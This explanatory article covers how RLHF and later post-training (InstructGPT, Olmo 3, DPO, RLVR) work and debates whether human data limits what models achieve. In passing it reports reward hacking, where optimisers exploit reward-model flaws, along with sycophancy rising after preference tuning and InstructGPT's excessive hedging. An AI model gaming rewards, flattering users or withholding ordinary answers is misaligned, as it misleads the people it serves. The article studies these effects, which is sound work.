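# Reinforcement learning from human feedback after pretraining, and whether human knowledge limits what it can produce

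## How are pretraining and human feedback combined?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It comes after pretraining, in which a large neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing. A pretrained model can continue almost any document. RLHF and the steps around it turn that model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern for later chat models.

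People supply both the pretraining text and the judgements used as feedback, so several researchers, including David Silver, Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy, doubt that a model trained this way can go far beyond what people already know and can recognise as good. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what each step optimises, whose judgements go into it, and how much of the training those judgements make up. It also matters whether developers still train models this way.

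"Two-stage" training here means pretraining followed by feedback tuning, although the feedback tuning itself has several steps. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) instead reserve the phrase for two of those later steps: fitting a model of human preferences and then optimising against it.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole:

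p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to make real text as probable as possible. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that product, which is the sum of a separate penalty, or loss, for each token. For example, if a document contains "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss at that token is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

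During pretraining, the next word of the document counts as the right answer, whether the document is a chemistry textbook or an inaccurate forum post about chemistry. No person grades the model's guesses. Anything that improves those guesses lowers the loss, and Liu and colleagues list linguistic patterns, factual knowledge and reasoning abilities among the things a network learns in the process.

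The result is a base model, which can be frustrating to talk to. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When they pasted in some code and asked what one of its variables was for, it listed four multiple-choice options instead of answering. (They chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not pick among the outputs.) These are sensible continuations of a web page, since a page with one writing exercise often has more. GPT-3 had been trained to continue pages, not to do what the user wanted.

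### From one prompt to a reward

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person called a demonstrator writes an example answer, which for the frog request is a story. The model is then trained to predict that story given the request, using the same next-token loss as before. After some thousands of such examples, the model's most probable continuation of a request is an attempt to fulfill it.

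Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity, there is no single correct answer to imitate. Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the next step uses comparisons. The fine-tuned model generates several frog stories, which differ because it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A person called a rater then ranks the stories by preference.

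These rankings train a reward model. It is usually a language model too, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r, for a request and an answer. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for data of this kind. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

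P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If one frog story scores 1.2 and another 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula predicts that a rater will choose the first story 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater preferred the first story and 1.31 if the rater preferred the second. Training on many pairs adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices about as well as they can.

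Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would also have given 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore doesn't change the predicted percentages. Comparisons can teach the network which of two stories people like better without establishing that either is good. The other 27% includes both raters who made a mistake and raters who have different tastes, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

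Reinforcement learning comes last. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer, gets the reward model's score for the whole answer, and the episode ends there. An algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable, limiting how far any one update can go. If π stands for the answer probabilities of the model in training and π₀ for those of the fine-tuned model it started from, the objective is to maximise

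E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

where x is a prompt and y an answer that the model in training has generated. The first term is the expected reward, and it pulls the model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The second is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It pulls the other way, towards the answers that were already likely after fine-tuning, and the number β sets its strength.

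Training limits how far the model can change because the reward model only estimates what people prefer, and it is fitted to a limited set of comparisons. Without that limit, the optimiser will eventually find strange answers that score well but that no rater would have liked.

The exchange rate between the two terms follows from the formula. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. An answer that has become a hundred times likelier than it was under the fine-tuned model then costs 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points of reward. The probabilities that would maximise the objective also have an exact form:

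π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The optimal policy multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's score divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to one. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero, but networks of this kind never assign exactly zero. With β at 0.02, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's relative odds by e to the power of 50, so the penalty alone still allows the policy to move far from the fine-tuned model. PPO only approximates this optimum.

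### InstructGPT as a worked case

InstructGPT's training method came from earlier work. Christiano and colleagues developed it in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, for continuing text in a given style and for summarising, and Stiennon and colleagues extended the work on summarising in 2020. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for.

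OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates had to pass a screening test that checked, among other things, how closely they agreed with the researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive material, and how well they answered delicate prompts. Of the 19 contractors who filled in a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, roughly nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree, and none had a doctorate. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The researchers generally told contractors to skip items that called for expertise they lacked. The feedback therefore reflected the knowledge of careful, educated generalists following OpenAI's written instructions.

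| Step | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | contractors 11,295; customers 1,430 | a written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | contractors 6,623; customers 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | customers 31,144 | nothing |

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The whole collection, including validation examples, came to about 620,000 tokens, or perhaps the length of five novels. Each ranking provided several comparisons, since ordering four answers yields six pairs and ordering nine yields 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept each prompt's pairs together as one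 training item.

During reinforcement learning, the model went through 256,000 episodes, about eight per prompt, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters scored every answer. The raters influenced this stage only through what the reward model had generalised from their earlier rankings. In principle, developers can keep collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model on them. OpenAI did some of this, but most of its comparisons came from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning and not yet reinforcement learning.

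Pairs of training contractors agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. Pairs in a second group, whom OpenAI hired to check the results and whose labels were not used for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. The researchers on the earlier summarising project had agreed with one another 73% of the time. Most training comparisons had only one contractor's label because of cost. Ouyang and colleagues also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the reward models learned preferences these contractors largely shared. It is weaker evidence about anyone outside a pool that one company recruited and instructed.

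The instructions given to contractors affected the results. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. InstructGPT was therefore evaluated by different priorities from those used to train its reward model. It also hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers suspected that this came partly from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows.

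All this took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the pretraining figure. This leaves out the reward model and the contractors' wages.

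Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and had contractors compare the outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. At every size, contractors most preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning, followed by the fine-tuned models, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt that included worked examples, and GPT-3 on its own. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the careful prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

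These comparisons measure which responses people preferred on everyday requests, and the people judging were similar to those who trained the reward model. Nearly half the prompts (45.6%) asked the model to generate text, and another 11% asked it to brainstorm. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that attempts the task will beat a 175-billion-parameter model that responds by listing more tasks, even if the smaller model knows no more. Part of the gain was in accuracy, though. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

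After reinforcement learning, the models scored worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. Raising β lowered the reward, and two of the reading scores still never fully recovered. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the updates worked better. It reversed most of the losses without changing which outputs contractors preferred, and OpenAI gave the name InstructGPT to the models trained with this mixture.

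### What post-training contains now

"Post-training" is now the usual word for everything after the base model, and the process has grown a good deal since 2022. Many developers release a model's final weights but not its training data, so it is hard to know what the model was trained on. Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, is one exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage in *Olmo 3* and have released the data for each. Their flagship model, Olmo 3 Think, writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer.

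The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning has also shifted. Olmo 3's first phase of pretraining uses a conventional mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages, academic papers and code. A second phase, called "midtraining", adds 100 billion tokens that deliberately include instructions and reasoning traces, so the base model has already seen some material like that used in fine-tuning. Such a base model is not entirely a product of human text.

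Supervised fine-tuning comes next, as in InstructGPT, but with about 2.25 million examples for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with under 13,000 for InstructGPT. Other language models wrote the reasoning and the answers, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both reasoning models from Chinese developers, so paid human demonstrators contribute almost none of the data at this step. For a large part of the coding data, up to 16 attempts per problem were run against test cases written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and only correct attempts were kept.

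Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, carries out the second step by learning from preferences without a separate reward model. It rearranges the reweighting formula given earlier to express an answer's reward through the model's own probabilities: up to a constant for each prompt, r = β × log( π / π₀ ). Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula removes the reward model, so one can train the language model directly on pairs, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with π₀ still serving as the anchor.

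The preferences for Olmo 3 Think came from a rule. Qwen 3 32B, a capable model from Alibaba, and the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B each answered the same 200,000 prompts, and the larger model's answer always counted as the chosen one, without any person or model comparing the two. An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows why they used pairs. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 across ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on the larger Qwen model's answers lowered the average to 64.5, which they attribute to those answers being weaker than the examples the model had already trained on. DPO on the same answers, each paired with the smaller model's, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between a good answer and a poor one after imitation had stopped helping.

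The third step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known solution and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, it runs a set of tests. For instructions such as a word limit, small functions check each constraint. The optimiser is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the optimiser subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero, so the model can't learn from the prompt and it is dropped from the batch.

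Olmo 3's developers left the KL penalty out of this step. They report that this is now common practice, that it allows freer updates, and that it caused neither instability nor over-optimisation in their runs. One plausible reason is that a check against a known answer is much harder to exploit than a model trained to predict what raters like, so the penalty is less necessary. That cannot be the whole explanation, because not all of the rewards labelled "verifiable" come from such a check. Of the 104,869 prompts, 21,387 are general chat, and for those another language model, by default Qwen 3 32B, scores the answer between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer.

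Post-training now also takes a more noticeable share of calendar time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took roughly 56 days to train, with about 47 spent on all phases of pretraining and 9 on the three steps after it. They then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors to produce version 3.1. This share can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's, which was measured in petaflop/s-days rather than days on a cluster. Pretraining still accounted for most of the processor time.

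The preference pairs of Olmo 3 Think contain no human preference data. The companion model, Olmo 3 Instruct, answers without writing out its reasoning first. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its preference data consists of 125,000 pairs from the same strong-against-weak rule, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations. The paper also found that the 7-billion-parameter version agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after the DPO step, and that the rate stayed elevated through RLVR. This habit grew during training on pairs that no human rater had ranked, even though it looks like flattery of human raters.

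People still contribute to training in other ways. Users of public chatbots wrote many of the prompts, subject experts wrote the exam answers used as references for some of the chat questions, and the developers tried their own informal test questions on candidate versions before choosing which to keep. Human preferences may also have an indirect influence, through any human feedback used to train the Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models that wrote and judged much of the data.

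Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, uses the same three steps, and Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent open efforts to build reasoning models skip preference tuning. These are all open projects with reasons to use less human labour, so the large commercial laboratories may still pay people to compare answers.

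## What limit do critics say this training has?

### Judging before the consequences

In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that language models owe their breadth to human knowledge and that this dependence will limit them. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning.

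Silver and Sutton grant that imitating people is enough to make an agent competent at a great many tasks, but they doubt it can take an agent further. They say developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and none of it contains proofs that nobody has found yet. In their historical example, an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism. One that learned 1,000 years ago might have used theism, and one that learned 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas, and Silver and Sutton think an agent will have to do the same.

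Human feedback doesn't solve this, in their view, because it consists of what they call prejudgement. A person judges what the agent proposes before anyone has seen what comes of it. Relying on such judgements "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", they write, because the agent cannot discover a better strategy that the rater undervalues. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers worked in roughly this way. They could rank recipes, for example, without anyone cooking them.

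Silver and Sutton would replace prejudgement with grounded reward, which comes from measuring an action's results. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels. A language tutor's could be the student's exam results, and a materials-design agent's could be the tensile strength of a simulated sample.

People can also supply grounded rewards. If someone bakes a cake from the assistant's recipe, eats it and reports whether it was tasty, the report is grounded because it measures what the recipe led to, even if they know nothing about baking. An expert who only reads the recipe and predicts a good cake has prejudged it. Silver and Sutton therefore object to people judging an output before seeing its results, but not to human judgement itself.

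Silver and Sutton don't explain their "usually", but their cake example suggests where the exceptions might be. For some requests, reading the answer is most of the consequence. A contractor who reads two stories about a time-travelling frog and enjoys one more is, in a sense, judging from experience, like someone who has eaten the cake. But a rater can find medical advice reassuring without knowing whether patients who followed it would recover. If that is right, RLHF could hit a ceiling early in some domains and hardly at all in others. This fits the hedged sentence better than a later one in the same essay, where they omit "usually" and write that agents trained in this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

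Grounded rewards can also be poor measures of what people want. Resting heart rate is a stand-in for fitness, much as a rating is a stand-in for a good answer, but a beta blocker lowers heart rate without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that would combine signals from the environment into a single reward suited to the user's goal. The user's reported satisfaction would correct the network over time. They concede that this doesn't guarantee an agent that does what people want, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. The design still uses some human judgement, but much less of it, and mostly after the agent has acted.

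### AlphaGo trained on opinions

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had made a related complaint eight months earlier. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, a post that Willison (2024) quoted on 8 August, Karpathy (2024) asked what would have happened if DeepMind had trained AlphaGo with RLHF.

AlphaGo played games of Go and was rewarded for winning. In Karpathy's hypothetical version, people choose the board position they prefer from each pair. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model learns to imitate their opinions, which he calls a "vibe check". The program then learns to play moves that lead to positions that the reward model scores highly. He thinks this would have produced nothing very interesting.

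One reason is that the opinions could be wrong. People may think a losing position looks strong, and the program would still play towards it. The other reason, which Karpathy considers much worse, is that the reward model is a huge network fitted to a limited set of positions. Some positions unlike any in that set will get very high scores by accident, and the optimiser soon finds them. The equivalent for a language model might be answering many different prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but the optimiser then finds others. Karpathy says they have to stop optimising after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

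Of these two faults, only the raters' mistakes about Go come from a limit on human knowledge. The program would inherit them even if the reward model copied the raters' opinions perfectly. The accidental high scores are an engineering problem caused by the reward model being an imperfect copy, and the program would find them even if the raters were infallible. The KL penalty exists to contain this problem, and a better reward model could reduce it without the raters learning anything.

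Karpathy didn't run this experiment, and Go is a favourable case for his argument. The rules of Go settle who has won easily and beyond dispute, so training on opinions would throw away a perfect signal. He points out that nobody has such a signal for a joke or a summary, and he thinks RLHF is useful on balance. An average person would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick a good one from a few candidates, so comparisons can improve a model beyond what its demonstrators could write. If raters can recognise work that they couldn't have produced, the "ceiling" is set by what they can recognise.

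In August 2024 Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a production language model, at scale and in an open domain. Large-scale reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) followed soon afterwards. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) reports that essentially every major developer released a reasoning model after DeepSeek-R1. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Karpathy as calling RLVR the de facto new major stage of training.

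This answers part of his complaint. He had asked for objective rewards in open-ended work, such as summarising an article or telling a joke. The automatic checks he described in December 2025 covered tasks like mathematics and code puzzles. For general chat, Olmo 3's developers still used scores from another language model as the reward, which is closer to his vibe check than to the objective reward of winning at Go.

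### Whether imitation is a useful start

Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published the transcript as *Richard Sutton*. In it, he objects to pretraining itself as well as to the supply of data. He says a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but denies that this teaches it what would happen. He also denies that the model has a goal, since predicting the next token doesn't influence which token comes next. He says language models have no ground truth because, without a goal, no answer counts as better than any other, so nothing in an ordinary conversation could show the model that it had said the wrong thing.

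Patel suggested that imitation could still provide a prior, meaning a reasonable starting point for experience to improve on. Sutton also rejected this, because a prior is a first guess about some truth, and he saw no such truth in next-token prediction. Patel pointed out that a model will give a prediction if asked how a user is likely to respond. Sutton replied that the model won't be surprised if the user does something else, meaning that it won't change as a result.

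Sutton's description fits pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reasonably well. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because there a score does make one answer better than another. The objection that the score measures the wrong thing repeats the argument about prejudgement. Sutton made an exception for mathematics when Patel mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation, but that a system has to learn from the physical world to know how it behaves.

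The following month, Patel gave a fuller reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He accepts that a language model learns what people would say, but he cares about whether this helps it learn from ground truth later, and he thinks it obviously does. Reinforcement learning has produced models that win Olympiad gold and write working applications, and success at both depends on something other than a rater's taste. Developers couldn't have trained a model to do either from scratch, because they needed the prior to start the process.

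GRPO supports his point, since a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. A network that had never seen human text would write gibberish, fail every time and not improve. Pretraining makes it likely that some attempts will succeed.

Patel's precedent also comes from Go. AlphaGo started by learning from human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned without them. Both played better than any person, but AlphaZero was stronger. He concludes that human data isn't necessarily harmful and, with enough scale, just stops helping much. In the spoken version, Patel (2025) added that AlphaZero also used much more computing power than AlphaGo, so the difference in strength doesn't show how much the human games held AlphaGo back, if at all.

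Sutton had already given Patel a historical answer, based on his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He said that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then use methods that scale with computation. In practice, he said, this has always turned out badly, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and others overtake them with more scalable methods. That may well be a fair summary of the field's history, but it is a claim about how researchers behave. A model that starts from human text could have no ceiling even if the people training it tended to make this mistake.

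A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two men were talking past each other, since Patel was thinking of science, mathematics and engineering while Sutton's example of intelligence was the human infant. This seems right. Sutton told Patel that understanding a squirrel would bring researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, but understanding a squirrel is less obviously relevant to whether a model can find a proof that no mathematician has found.

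Patel concedes that people build the environments in which RLVR takes place. He also concedes that a model learns roughly one bit from the reward at the end of an episode, even if the episode is tens of thousands of tokens long, and that it stops learning once it is in use. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence and then build successors that follow Sutton's approach.

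### What the critics are building

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. He wants it to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest seed round ever, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Four of the six cofounders worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

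Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* repeats remarks from the magazine Wired in which Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. Patel had used the same comparison, borrowed from the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to defend the use of human data. He wrote that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels, so burning fossil fuels along the way was not a dead end.

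Folha de Pernambuco also describes Ineffable as working in secrecy. Kahn's report of 7 September 2026 covers Ineffable's funding, staff and commitment to reinforcement learning, but mentions no published results.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. They eventually want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that can learn and plan as it goes while using 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on an investor's podcast, Javed says this is impossible with current hardware, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts.

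The nearer goal is continual learning. Updating a network on one new example at a time tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton and Javed plan to have the network learn a separate step size for every weight, so that most weights barely change with each new example. They would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety the network started with. Sutton and his colleagues had published an algorithm of this second kind, continual backprop, in *Nature* before the company existed.

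Oak Lab was still in its earliest stages when Nichols (2026) reported on its launch in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Sutton told Sequoia's interviewers that the founders had "a vision and inklings" of how to take the steps ahead. Coverage of the launch mentions no results. Neither company yet provides evidence that learning from experience goes further than human feedback does.

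The founders also sound less hostile to pretraining in this interview than Sutton did with Patel. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, as well as post-training, and says his one big objection is that models stop learning afterwards. But they don't think more data from other models will help much. Javed argues that engineers still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. This argument would apply to Olmo 3, whose developers chose the models, filters and tests that produced its training examples.

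### Three limits and four standards

Several different claims run together in this debate, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Limit | Claim | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data limit | Predicting human text cannot yield more than people already know | Silver and Sutton |
| Judgement limit | Training on ratings cannot produce good behaviour that raters fail to value | Silver and Sutton; Karpathy |
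| Reach limit | Tuning only makes likelier what the base model could already produce | None of the three outright |

Sutton describes the data limit differently, saying that language models don't understand the world themselves and instead mimic people who do. In June 2026 he added that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries, as The Decoder reported in *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This second claim is about a missing ability, and one could test it separately from any claim about the data.

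Silver and Sutton come closest to describing the reach limit when they observe that strong priors from human data reduced the need for exploration, which in reinforcement learning means trying actions that don't yet look best. The reweighting formula for RLHF gives some reason to take this limit seriously, because it multiplies the probability that the model already gave each answer. If the model would write a certain proof once in a trillion attempts, the proof will almost certainly never appear during training, so a reward can't reinforce it.

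If pretraining had somehow given a model a correct theory that every chemist rejects, the data limit would be false, but raters with a background in chemistry might still mark the theory down until the model stopped mentioning it. If raters would recognise a brilliant proof but the base model never writes one, the reach limit would explain the failure, not the judgement limit.

"Exceeding humans" can also mean several things. The easiest people to exceed are the demonstrators. InstructGPT's contractors were generalists who wrote short answers, and a model could write better ones without being remarkable. Exceeding the raters means getting things right that they would get wrong on their own. Exceeding the best experts in a field, as AlphaGo did in Go, is harder still. The most demanding standard is to go beyond everything people know by producing something no one had worked out.

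Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the ones that sound easier. A graduate student can prove a small new theorem without being better than the best mathematicians in the field. And because each person knows only a small part of what humanity knows, a model could beat every specialist in an exam on fifty subjects just by collecting existing knowledge, without adding to it.

Silver and Sutton use more than one of these standards. They seem to compare models with the best people when they write that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important areas. They compare models with everything people know so far when they write that new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data. Their argument is stronger for the second comparison, because a model could know far more than any one person and still be unable to add anything to human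 knowledge.

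## Is a model trained to predict human text limited to what people know?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, mistakes included, so even a perfect model would seem to be limited to what those people knew. David Silver said in April 2025 that going "beyond what humans know" will require a different type of method (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*).

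The cleanest way to test this data limit is to leave human feedback aside and consider a model that has only learned to predict text. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives a small mathematical model of that case. Each question is a list of attributes q, each either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of them:

a = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + qₚwₚ

The weights w describe the world, and nobody sees them directly. People see the correct answers to some questions, estimate the weights from them, and write down questions and answers. The computer is trained only on what they wrote and learns to predict what people would say.

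Suppose there is only one person, who writes down everything they have observed, and the computer starts from the same assumptions about the weights. It will then answer every question exactly as that person would, including the ones they get wrong. If the person leaves some observations out, the computer will generally do worse than they do. The data limit is therefore true in this simplest case, but not when people make random errors, when several people have seen different things, or when the computer draws better conclusions than people do from the same observations.

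### Cancelling individual errors

Many chess players who reach the same position might choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that has learned these percentages perfectly and picks moves at the same rates will also play the best move 40% of the time. If it always picks the most likely move instead, it will play the best move every time. Although the players chose a bad move 60% of the time, their mistakes were spread over six moves, so the best move was still the most common choice.

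Developers control this with a setting called temperature. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the best move's probability rises from 40% to 73%, and at 0.25, to 98%.

Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't help when a bad move is more popular than the best one. Suppose 45% of players take a pawn that looks free but isn't, 30% find the best move, and the rest are split among other moves. A model that matches these frequencies finds the best move 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, but never finds it if it always picks the most likely move. Lowering the temperature reduces mistakes that people make independently, but makes the mistakes they share more frequent.

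*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on real games. It defines transcendence as a model outperforming the best of the experts who produced its training data, and proves that plain sampling can't achieve this if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any given situation. A perfectly trained model then gives each move the average of the probabilities the experts gave it, so its expected score is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's. More data doesn't help, but sampling at a low temperature can, provided that the most popular answers are good enough.

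The games came from Lichess, a free chess site whose database held about a billion games for the first ten months of 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and forfeited a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

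At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although a later passage puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. At high temperatures, they didn't outperform the players they were trained on, as the proof predicts. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and then lose the game with a blunder.

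The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes more random errors, but that a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random errors. Players rated 1500 would then have fewer random errors to cancel and more weaknesses in common. Consistent with this, players' choices varied less in the 1500 data than in the other two sets, but the researchers could only measure this in positions that came up at least a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

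The effect is real, but it disappeared well below the level of a chess master. Zhang and colleagues say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

Some of the same researchers later repeated the experiment with facts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made up a large set of facts about fictional people and places, which couldn't have appeared in GPT-2's pretraining data. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on text from simulated experts, each of whom was right on about 20% of the facts and wrong at random on the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. The model can outperform the experts because the correct answer only has to be more common than any particular wrong one, even if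 most experts get it wrong.

### Combining what different people know

One advantage of learning from many authors is that their random errors can average out. Another is that people know different things, and a model can collect what they know without averaging it. Cunningham gives the example of a language model that answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. This works because most of what people write about water comes from people who know something about it. It works badly for astrology, where the people who write the most aren't a good guide to what is true. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in October 2023 what Virgos are like, it listed traits as if they were facts.

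Abreu and colleagues show that with two experts, a model that samples from its learned probabilities can beat both only if, on average, the expert who is better on a question is also more likely to have written about it. The model doesn't need a low temperature to do this, because the proof that plain sampling can't beat the experts assumes that everyone is equally likely to write about everything. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was almost perfect when there were enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, and it fell as they wrote more about other subjects.

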